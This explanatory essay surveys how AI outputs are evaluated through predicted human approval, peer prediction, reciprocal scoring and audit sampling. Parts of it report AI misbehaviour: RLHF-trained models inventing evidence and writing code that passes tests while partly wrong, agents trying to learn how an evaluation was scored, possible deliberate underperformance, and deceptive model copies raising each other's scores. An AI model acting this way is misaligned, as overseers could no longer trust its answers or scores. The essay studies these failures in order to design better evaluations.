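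A proposal from AI safety research turns this observation into a training method. An oracle, in this field, is an AI system that can act only by answering questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a counterfactual oracle, which can earn a reward only when nobody sees its answer. After the oracle answers a question, a random draw leads to one of two outcomes:

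- Usually, people read the answer, and the oracle's reward is zero whether or not the answer proves correct.
- Occasionally, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically with a proper scoring rule.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) calls these read mode and reward mode. The oracle can't increase its reward by influencing readers, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer, which is 70% in the poll example.

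Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 and the network published a forecast of 6, the company earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true for this company when published. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. The method therefore removes the incentive to manipulate people, but its forecasts are wrong once people have read them.

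Learning only from hidden answers also uses data inefficiently. If the system hides 1% of the answers, the oracle learns from only 100 of every 10,000 questions. Users get no answer to those 100, and they can't ask a second oracle instead, because the first would then be predicting a world that the second had influenced. Hiding more answers speeds up learning but makes the oracle less useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes hiding answers only in the world model that the system uses for planning. Users would then see every answer, but the predictions would depend on how accurately that model represents a world without the answers.

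A laboratory that only wants to evaluate a model can avoid most of this drawback by hiding every prediction until the survey ends and then scoring them all. The drawback remains if the laboratory wants to use the predictions, for instance to choose a policy before asking the people it affects.

### Training against predicted approval

Developers often use predictions of human responses to train other models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which of two new answers a person would prefer. Developers then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, because asking people to judge every answer would be too slow and expensive.

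The reward model scores some answers too highly, and training rewards the language model for producing them. Over-optimisation occurs when predicted approval keeps rising but real approval stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without paying for millions of human judgments. They used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then selected answers by the smaller models' scores and scored those answers with the large model.

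In the simplest version, a language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. The average score from the large model followed the formula

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers differ from the model's usual ones, *α* is the initial benefit of selection, and *β* is how quickly errors reduce that benefit. The score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

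Noise explains part of the gap between predicted and real approval. Suppose the reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average then has an expected true quality only 1 point above average. But with this noise alone, picking higher-scoring answers would still always raise expected quality. Gao and colleagues conclude that the falling scores must have another cause as well. For example, the reward model may make larger errors on the unusual answers that strong optimisation finds.

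Collecting more human preferences helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which the largest achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 41%. In one of the paper's experiments, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best scores. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two, but both fitted far better than steady growth. The paper recommends letting a model move further from its starting point only in line with the logarithm of the amount of preference data.

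Both studies used a model in place of people, so the exact figures may not apply to human approval. They still show why a reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers, which is a score on a human-response task, can mislead. Accuracy may be high for typical answers but low for answers selected for their high reward-model scores. To measure accuracy on those selected answers, a developer has to ask people to judge them.

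### Approval without correctness

Even if people prefer the optimised answers, those answers may be no more correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions about long stories and programming problems. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a story and ten minutes to judge a program. The researchers compared these judgments with known correct answers, before and after the model's RLHF training.

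| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | People's error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, and people accepted more wrong answers. When the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, people judged 65.1% of its wrong answers about stories to be correct, up from 41.0%. The trained model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence from the story. In programming, it wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests despite being partly wrong.

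The story results have a serious weakness. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories so short that, in about 86% to 88% of cases, the model being trained did not have enough of the story to determine the answer. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could reward answers that sounded right but could not check whether they were correct. When the researchers supplied the full stories, used a newer model and made some smaller changes, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

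Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human judgments or retrain the programming model, for which the code had cut off roughly a third of the problems. They also accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. Their result suggests that approval and correctness can rise together when the reward model has enough information to identify a correct answer. The original result is better evidence of what happens when that information is missing. Experts judging a proof they cannot fully check are in a similar position, so the danger of being misled may be greatest for the work that most needs an anchor.

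*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) provides more recent evidence on what people approve of. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and first tested how well it kept to correct answers when a simulated user pushed back. It was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree with the user almost regardless of the facts. About 400 people then used one of these versions, or a mildly agreeable one, to discuss policy or improve an email. The most accurate version received lower ratings for respectfulness and satisfaction than the others.

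However, people rated the two agreeable versions no higher than the model with no special instructions. The accuracy figures and the ratings also come from different tasks, and the researchers changed the model's instructions rather than its training. The study therefore shows that a developer who chose between versions by user satisfaction could reject the most accurate one, but it does not show that training for approval would produce the least accurate one.

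Approval settles which answer people like, but it is only evidence of which answer is correct. An evaluator measuring correctness should include some answers with known errors and report how often people approve of them. If that share rises after training, higher approval is a warning that the model may have become better at getting wrong answers approved.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

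Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is the best known of the public leaderboards that rank models by people's preferences. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It uses the votes to estimate a score for each model, allowing for the strength of its opponents.

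A developer can raise its published score by testing several versions privately and releasing the one that does best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before it released Llama 4. Luck affects every score, so the highest of 27 will usually overstate the quality of the version that earned it.

Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

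Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was statistical noise. This is true, but a developer exploits that noise by keeping the highest score. The intervals were about 20 points either side of each score. If they are 95% intervals, the highest score among 27 identical copies would be about 20 points too high on average.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports in one passage that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points in a simulation, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. Arena objects that the researchers chose the amount of variation in the simulation arbitrarily. Arena itself estimates an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. On a chess-style rating scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of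 comparisons, and an 11-point lead means winning about 52%.

New votes correct a lucky score, but the leaderboard still measures voters' preferences. A developer may have selected a version that voters really do prefer, perhaps for its tone or formatting, but that is no better at anything else. In April 2025, Arena said that the Llama 4 version on its leaderboard was a "customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

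Training on Arena's data may also help more on the leaderboard than elsewhere. Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. Arena points out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses a model as the judge, so the result does not show how much human votes would change.

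Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would instead mark the released model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes. The new votes reduce the effect of luck, but developers can still select the version that most pleases voters. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) notes that preference rankings reward perceived helpfulness and do little to ensure factual correctness, and *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) argues that such evaluations remain vulnerable to manipulation.

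Selecting the best-scoring version of a model can distort a test of its predictions. If a laboratory scores 27 versions on one survey and reports only the best, that version will probably do worse on the next survey. The laboratory should record how many versions it tried and score the chosen one on new questions.

### Finding the stored answers

The simplest way to get a high score is to read the correct answers. They can be in a model's training data, which is called contamination, but a model that can run programs and search files may also find them during the test. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents taking part in an evaluation had tried to learn how it was scored.

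The best protection is a prospective test, in which the staff freeze the model's predictions before anyone answers the survey, so there are no answers for the model to find. If they froze the predictions halfway through the survey, the model might find the partial results, which would already be close to the final ones. The staff should also keep the scoring program and the frozen predictions where the model cannot change them.

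The staff can plant a few false results in the files for questions that people have already answered. Suppose 48% of people supported a tax and the staff change the stored figure to 71%. A model that predicts 71% has probably read the file, especially if it repeats several other planted figures. The staff can also compare the model's scores on stored and new questions of similar difficulty. If its average error is 2 points on the stored questions and 5 on the new ones, it may have had access to the stored answers. A low score does not prove inability, because a model could deliberately underperform.

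## Can predicting other people's judgments lead to true answers on questions nobody can check?

Predicting other people's judgments can lead to true answers if enough of those people have the relevant knowledge or can work it out. But if only one forecaster has that knowledge, most methods of this kind reward that forecaster for withholding it. For example, most would reward a model for not reporting an error in a proof if no mathematician could spot that error.

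These methods reward honest answers by comparing people's reports with each other. Researchers designed them for questions that no later event will settle. For example, nobody can observe how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 in 2020 under a mask mandate that the government never imposed, so an ordinary forecasting tournament can't score estimates of that number. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 of these methods.

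### Scoring forecasters against another panel

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose paying forecasters to predict the forecasts of a separate panel. Their method has four steps:

1. Recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two teams that cannot communicate.
2. Ask every forecaster for an estimate.
3. Find the median estimate of each team.
4. Pay each forecaster according to the squared distance between their own estimate and the other team's median. The smaller the distance, the larger the prize.

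The wording of the question also affects the forecast. Governments are more likely to impose mask mandates when an epidemic is severe, so a forecaster who believes that masks save lives might still predict more deaths "if there is a mandate" than if there isn't. Karger and colleagues therefore tell forecasters to assume that the policy starts immediately and that nothing else changes. The policy's estimated effect is the difference between this forecast and a baseline forecast.

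They explain the incentives with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. All three win a prize if their estimates match. Answering zero takes no effort, a quick web search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. All three choosing the same one of these numbers is an equilibrium. If Bob and Charlie say zero, for example, Anna loses the prize by saying anything else, however good her modelling is.

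If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they can win only by doing it too, which leaves 500 million as the only equilibrium. The same holds if forecasters know that somebody in the group works in good faith but don't know who.

This argument assumes that everyone who does the work reaches the same number, but that number can still be wrong. Three conscientious forecasters who rely on the same flawed epidemic model will agree on a wrong figure. The argument also assumes that the forecasters think highly of the panel. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out that good forecasters who expect many weak ones will predict the weak forecasters' answer, so everyone will converge on it.

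### A test on questions with known answers

Karger and colleagues first tried the method on questions that would soon have answers. In June 2021 they asked 1,479 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the price of oil, new COVID-19 cases in India and the number of earthquakes worldwide. They excluded 195 people for reasons such as failing an attention check, which left 1,284 in three randomly assigned groups:

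- The Brier group could win $100 by coming closest to the actual outcomes.
- The reciprocal group could win $100 by coming closest to the forecasts of 17 "superforecasters", people with outstanding results in earlier tournaments.
- The control group entered a lottery for the same prizes, regardless of accuracy.

The table shows each group's median error in standardised units, where lower is better. The primary measure uses each person's middle estimate. The secondary measure also includes their estimates of how low or high the figure might be.

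| Group | Primary measure | Secondary measure |
|---|---|---|
| No accuracy incentive | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring clearly beat having no incentive. It did not differ significantly from Brier scoring on the primary measure (*p* = 0.40) but was worse on the secondary one (*p* = 0.03). The primary result doesn't establish that the two are equally good. The groups' mean errors differed by 0.06 in favour of Brier scoring, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.19, so the difference could be as large as the whole benefit of Brier scoring over no incentive (0.18).

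The set-up also made it easy for participants to answer honestly. As Lehmann notes, they were predicting experts whom they had reason to trust more than themselves, rather than another group like their own. The instructions told them that being accurate was the best way to win. The superforecasters' prizes depended on the real outcomes, which gave them a reason to be right that they would not have on a question nobody can check.

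The reciprocal group did not always predict the superforecaster panel well when the panel disagreed with ordinary participants. For daily cases in India, the panel's median forecast was about 75,000, the reciprocal group's was 122,000, and the Brier group's was 118,000. People in both groups apparently gave their own best guess on this question. The method is meant to encourage this, but the result also shows how hard it is to predict people who know more.

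### A test without answers

In the second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks in summer 2020 estimating American deaths from COVID-19. They made baseline forecasts and then estimated deaths under 11 policies and two bundles of policies.

The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020. Their combined forecasts implied that a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would together save about 48,000 lives that year. A stay-at-home order alone would save 27,500, and a $20 billion prize for a vaccine would save none. But the teams could read the same epidemic models and news stories, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

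The researchers could check only the baseline forecasts directly, and these were too optimistic. The median forecast for 2020 was 285,000 deaths, but the actual figure was about 379,000, above the forecasters' 75th percentile. For 2021, the forecasters expected about 110,000 deaths and gave a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the country had reported almost 317,000 by 29 September. These errors don't necessarily change how the policies rank, but the number of lives a policy can save depends on how many people would otherwise die.

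Later research supports parts of the ranking. A European study found that banning large gatherings was one of the less effective measures, and the forecasters had ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from last. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. The studies defined the policies differently, so neither comparison is conclusive. Astral Codex Ten adds that even agreement with the best scientific paper would not be impressive, because the forecasters could have found that paper and repeated its results.

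Nineteen of the forecasters completed an anonymous survey afterwards. Seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, and the two differed by about 15% on average. Three said one reason was that they might have had information the other team lacked.

### When one forecaster knows more than the panel

Suppose a model assigns a 5% probability to a proof being correct but predicts that the panel's median estimate will be 80%. If the panel answers as predicted, an honest report of 5% has a squared error of 0.56 (0.75²), while a report of 80% has an error of zero.

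The same problem affects any game that rewards matching answers. In an example from Waggoner and Chen (2014), *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, two players score points by typing the same word for a picture. A player who recognises a woodcock may do better to type "bird", because the other player may not know the species. Waggoner and Chen prove that such games elicit common knowledge, which is what both players know, know that the other knows, and so on.

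Rewarding forecasters for matching other people can make them withhold even ordinary private information. Suppose everyone has read a published estimate of 100, and each forecaster also has a private clue that is just as reliable. A forecaster whose clue points to 120 should believe 110. She should also expect other people's clues to average 110 and their honest forecasts to average 105. If her prize depends only on matching them, she should report 105. If the others reason the same way, she should report 102.5, and further rounds of this reasoning bring her report down toward the published estimate of 100.

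Karger and colleagues avoid this outcome in their mathematical model by assuming that forecasters start without a shared estimate. They also assume that forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. Caring about the truth would only partly help here. If everyone in the example cared equally about the truth and the prize, the forecaster would report about 106.7 instead of 110.

Their practical answer is to use large teams whose members share what they find. Suppose a forecaster has read a relevant article in a little-known language, and each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it. The chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the forecaster should expect the other team's median to reflect the article.

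This calculation depends heavily on the 10%. The team misses the article 61% of the time if each person's chance of finding it is 1%, and 95% of the time if that chance is 0.1%. The chances also aren't independent if everyone on the team has a similar background. And whoever finds the information has to convince the others, because one person's forecast hardly moves a median. Convincing them may be easy with an article that someone can translate. But if nobody on the team can follow the argument that a proof is wrong, adding people with the same limitations won't help.

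*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a different remedy. Forecasters make predictions one after another, and each sees all the earlier ones. After every prediction, the market has a fixed chance of closing, and the final prediction is used as the correct answer. Forecasters earn money for improving on the previous prediction, except for the last few, who receive a flat fee. If someone raises the forecast from 60% to 80% and the market closes at 90%, that person scores 0.9 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.19.

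A well-informed forecaster can benefit from being honest in this market because later participants can learn from her prediction. But the proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs and updates them perfectly. Later participants must also have enough independent information, or an early forecaster could profit by misleading them. People who cannot assess a proof have no such information, so they would have to decide how far to trust the model.

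This problem would be fairly simple to test directly. Researchers could tell one participant an answer the others cannot work out, such as an unpublished laboratory result, and then see what that participant reports under each method.

### Surprisingly popular answers

A puzzle shows how an informed minority can reveal itself. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many full turns does it make? The correct answer is 4. The ratio of the radii gives the obvious answer, 3, but travelling around the large circle adds another turn.

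Suppose 70 of 100 people answer 3 to a tricky question and 30 answer 4, which is correct, so a majority vote gives the wrong answer. Everyone also predicts how the others will answer. The people who answered 4 know that the question is tricky and predict that 25% will say 4, while those who answered 3 don't realize this and predict only 5%.

| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Information score |
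|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 89% | −0.23 |
| 4 | 30% | 11% | 1.31 |

The answer 4 is "surprisingly popular", meaning that more people gave it than the group predicted. The Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method by the economist Dražen Prelec, rewards such answers. Its information score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between an answer's actual share and its predicted share, where the predicted share is the geometric mean of people's predictions. A separate score rewards people for predicting the others' answers accurately.

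*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) shows that truthful answers maximise the expected score even for people who think they hold a minority view. People who answer 4 in the example expect to be outnumbered, but they expect their answer to be more common than most people predict. The proof requires a large group of people who start with the same beliefs, and Lehmann notes that real respondents often start with very different beliefs.

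According to Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity*, the method's big advantage over prediction markets is that the organisers never need to learn the truth. But a surprisingly popular answer can be false, as when 10% of people believe a false rumour and the group predicts that only 4% will. The method can also miss a correct answer that is too rare. If only one person in 100 had given the correct answer, 4, and the group had predicted 2%, that answer would have been surprisingly unpopular. The method can therefore recover an informed minority's knowledge, but it may well miss something that only one forecaster knows.

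There is little evidence on whether the scoring itself makes people more honest. Lehmann found that most experiments simply assure participants that honesty will maximise their reward, without explaining the method. This often works. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec (2013), people donated 44% of their earnings when the donation was real but said they would donate 77% when it was hypothetical. With the assurance, the hypothetical figure was 47%. But this shows only that people believed the assurance, and the experiment asked about their own intentions, which are much easier to report than the answer to a difficult question.

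### Peer prediction between models

Researchers have also used this approach to evaluate AI models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answer by how well it helps a third model predict someone else's answer. Each round has three roles:

- The source gives the answer that the researchers want to score.
- The target answers the same question.
- The expert, which can be a much smaller model, estimates the probability of the target's answer, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it.

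The source's score is

ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

The source scores 0.41 if its answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.3, and −0.69 if its answer lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1. The researchers repeat this with different sources, targets and experts, then average each participant's scores.

In slides about the paper, Qiu and colleagues explain the idea with the circle puzzle. People who know that the answer is 4 can guess that others will say 3, but people who believe it is 3 are unlikely to guess that anyone will say 4. So a well-informed answer should help the expert predict less informed answers more than a less informed answer helps predict well-informed ones.

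The researchers tested the method on about 37,000 questions from 85 subject areas, including mathematics, medicine and law. They used the correct answers only to check the results. In one test, the participants were Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the expert was a model with 7 billion. The larger models generally scored higher.

Another test measured whether the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion. The scores separated the answers better as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and they still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger. When the small models judged the answers directly instead, they did worse than random guessing on deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

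Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has an advantage because it can't solve the problem itself and has to rely on the source's answer, so an honest answer helps it more and a deceptive one misleads it more. Peer prediction also worked as a training signal. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it further to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even with a 135-million-parameter expert.

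The results were much weaker for detecting mistakes than for detecting deception. The table shows how strongly the scores for individual answers correlated with whether the answers were correct. The participants in this test were models with between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
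| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to receive higher peer prediction scores than correct ones. Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome are usually low, but that doesn't explain why this one was negative. When the researchers averaged scores within subject areas, the correlation with accuracy was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

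Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on questions with known answers and choosing the best, so the method still needs some questions that people can check. An expert that works well on exam questions may also fail on research that nobody can assess. The study can't show whether this happens, because all of its questions had known answers and even its largest models are from 2024.

The mathematical guarantees depend on strong assumptions. If all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives higher rewards on average. If their beliefs differ, the guarantee is only approximate and requires many participants and experts. Suppose the limits on how much one answer can reveal about another and on how much beliefs differ add up to 2 nats. For a four-option question, the formula then requires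 about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts to ensure, with 95% probability, that a participant gains less than 0.1 by lying. The training experiment used four participants and one expert.

The method also doesn't reward a model for revealing something that only it knows. If the information doesn't help the expert predict anyone else's answer, including it won't raise the score. The slides propose a large and diverse group, so that no model can be sure it is the only one with the information. But Qiu and colleagues call this remedy and a similar one for collusion "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

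### Collusion

In reciprocal scoring, two friends on different teams can agree on a number and skip the research. Karger and colleagues recommend keeping the teams anonymous, monitoring their discussions and using more than two teams. To discourage laziness, they suggest requiring forecasters to contribute visibly to the discussion and having outside judges rate their explanations.

These precautions can't remove every bad equilibrium. Waggoner and Chen show that, without verification, it is virtually impossible to design a method that rules out equilibria in which people reveal nothing. In the picture game, for example, two players could type "picture" every time and always match.

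People can coordinate on false reports without talking to each other. Lehmann describes an experiment in which Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) had online workers play a simple peer prediction game many times. The workers soon settled on false reports that paid better than the truth, while a comparison group with fixed pay was more honest. The game made this unusually easy because players could see what each combination of reports would pay. Telling the truth in the game took no effort, but people with fixed pay might not do the work on a question that requires hours of research.

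Copies of the same AI model may need even less practice, because they tend to make the same choices. In the SILICA experiments, copies of a model usually agreed on the same name even when each saw the list in a different order. If copies give the same wrong answer for the same reason, this would help the expert predict their answers, and they could earn high scores without planning to cooperate.

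Qiu and colleagues tested how many deceptive participants the method can tolerate, using four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies scored higher when one copy was deceptive, but the deceptive copies scored higher when there were two or three. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. The deceptive copies were only following the same instruction, and models that deliberately tried to raise each other's scores might be harder to catch.

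*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), co-written by some of the researchers who proposed reciprocal scoring, recommends treating measures based on other people's judgments as imperfect proxies, and trusting them only if they prove useful in other ways, such as by predicting facts that people can check. An evaluator could therefore mix checkable questions with uncheckable ones and score the checkable answers against the truth. Participants who couldn't tell which questions were checkable would lose points by agreeing on false answers, but a strong model might be able to tell.

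## Can predicted verdicts replace most human evaluation?

Predicted verdicts can replace most human evaluation if a model predicts the evaluator accurately, occasional mistakes are acceptable, and the evaluator's opinion is what matters. Comparing a few hundred randomly chosen predictions with the evaluator's actual verdicts can then show that disagreements are uncommon, but not that there are none. It also can't reveal mistakes that the evaluator would make too.

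### How the scheme works

Suppose an AI model has written 10,000 computer programs, and a laboratory has one trusted engineer with time to review 300 of them. The laboratory could extend her judgment to the rest in five steps:

1. Specify the evaluator, the question she answers and the time she has for each program.
2. Ask a model for the probability that she would accept each of the 10,000 programs.
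3. Freeze the predictions, then choose 300 programs at random.
4. Have the engineer review those 300 without seeing the predictions.
5. Score the predictions with a proper scoring rule. If they are accurate enough, use them as verdicts on the other 9,700.

A predictor that doesn't know which programs the engineer will review in the audit (step 4) gets the best expected score by predicting carefully on all of them. The organisers would also have to raise the prizes for paid human forecasters as audits became rarer. If they audit 3% of the items, a prize of $33 per audited item is worth about $1 per prediction.

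Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed this idea in the mid-2010s in blog posts on counterfactual oversight. In his version, an AI system acts on its own estimate of how a human overseer would judge each option. Occasionally, a randomly selected decision goes to the overseer, who provides the real judgment. Because this sampling continues while the system is in use, it covers new kinds of decisions as they arise, which a fixed training set might not. Reward models also predict human judgments, but their predictions become less reliable when other models are trained against them.

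### Predicting one researcher's conclusions

*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, Part 1 (2019), describes a small trial, based on Christiano's ideas, of the scheme with human forecasters. The evaluator was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for assessing books by checking a few of their claims. She picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that Britain's legal climate was more favourable to industrialisation than continental Europe's. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a first estimate of its accuracy.

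Nineteen forecasters, recruited through effective altruism events and forecasting websites, then predicted what Van Nostrand would conclude about each claim after researching it for about 45 minutes. They received a base payment, plus more if they outperformed the group's combined forecast. Van Nostrand drew eight of the ten claims at random and researched them for six hours in total. The organisers let her read the forecasters' sources and arguments, but not their predictions or opinions. After reaching her conclusions, she read the full comments and predictions and did not revise any of her conclusions.

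*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, Part 2, reports that the combined forecasts had an average log score of −0.5, where higher is better. That is roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to something that happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored about −4, roughly the score for giving such an event a 5% chance. A second group of forecasters, whom the organisers recruited from an online crowdwork site after the first group had finished, also scored about −4. They didn't know who the evaluator was, which made her conclusions harder to predict. The 95% intervals for the two groups also overlapped for most of the forecasting period, so eight claims are too few to show how much better the first group was.

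The forecasts were accurate but expensive. The organisers estimated that a combined forecast cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand and provided 72% as much information per unit of resources. This implies that the forecasts provided about 86% as much information as her research (0.72 × 1.2), if her conclusions were unbiased.

If a prediction costs *c* times as much as a verdict and the evaluator audits a share *a* of the items, the scheme costs *c* + *a* times as much as having her evaluate everything. With *c* = 1.2, it can't save money however few claims she audits, although it could still save her time. If an AI model's predictions cost 1% as much as a verdict and she audits 3% of the items, the scheme costs 4% as much as full evaluation. Human forecasting might also become cheaper, since most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim.

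The trial is weak evidence of how the scheme would work at scale. Van Nostrand audited 80% of the claims, so the trial didn't show whether forecasters would work as hard if she audited 3%. The forecasters' research may also have influenced the conclusions they were predicting. By her informal estimate, their notes saved her up to an hour on a claim. In two earlier, much smaller trials by the same team, predictions matched her evaluations poorly.

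### What 300 audits can rule out

Suppose the engineer reviews 300 of the 10,000 programs and agrees with every predicted verdict. If the true disagreement rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the laboratory can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. A rate of 1% would still mean 100 disagreements across the 10,000 programs. If the engineer had disagreed with one of the 300 verdicts, the upper limit would have been about 1.6%.

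An audit of this size will usually miss very rare mistakes altogether. If 10 of the 10,000 predictions are wrong, each has a 97% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%.

| Wrong predictions among 10,000 | Chance that 300 audits find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 95% |

The engineer would need to review about 2,600 programs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten wrong predictions. If only one prediction were wrong, she would need to review 9,500.

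How much this matters depends on how much harm a mistake does. A hundred programs with awkward formatting are a nuisance, but one that leaks customer records could cost more than the engineer's salary. The agreement rate doesn't reflect this difference. A forecaster who always predicts that a venture capitalist will turn a company down may be right 99 times in 100, yet miss the one investment that would have earned most of the money.

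The laboratory can therefore audit a larger share of the risky items. Suppose it identifies 500 programs that handle sensitive data and has the engineer review 200 of them, plus 100 of the other 9,500. If all ten wrong predictions are among the 500, she has a 99% chance of finding at least one. But if all ten are among the others, her chance is 10%, compared with 26% if she had reviewed 300 programs chosen at random from all 10,000. The method therefore depends on how well the laboratory can identify the risky programs. To estimate the overall disagreement rate, the laboratory also has to weight the results from the two groups by the groups' sizes.

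Even an excellent predictor will rarely match the engineer on all 300 audits. If she departs from her usual verdict on 5% of programs because she is tired or misreads something, a model that always predicts her usual verdict will differ from her actual verdict about 15 times. Having her review some programs twice would show how many disagreements to expect.

### How many human verdicts a model can save

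A laboratory may care more about the share of programs that are good than about each program. Predicted verdicts can also help estimate this share, because the audits can be used to correct the estimate. Suppose a model predicts that the engineer would accept 90% of all 10,000 programs. Among the 300 she audited, it predicted she would accept 91%, but she accepted 86%. Its predictions were 5 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all the programs is 90 − 5 = 85%.

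This correction removes the model's bias, but the estimate still depends on only 300 human verdicts. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how much the predictions can add. If *ρ* is the correlation between predicted and actual verdicts, the predictions make each audit worth at most

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

audits without them. With a correlation of 0.5, 300 audits are worth at most 400. With a correlation of 0.9, they are worth up to about 1,580.

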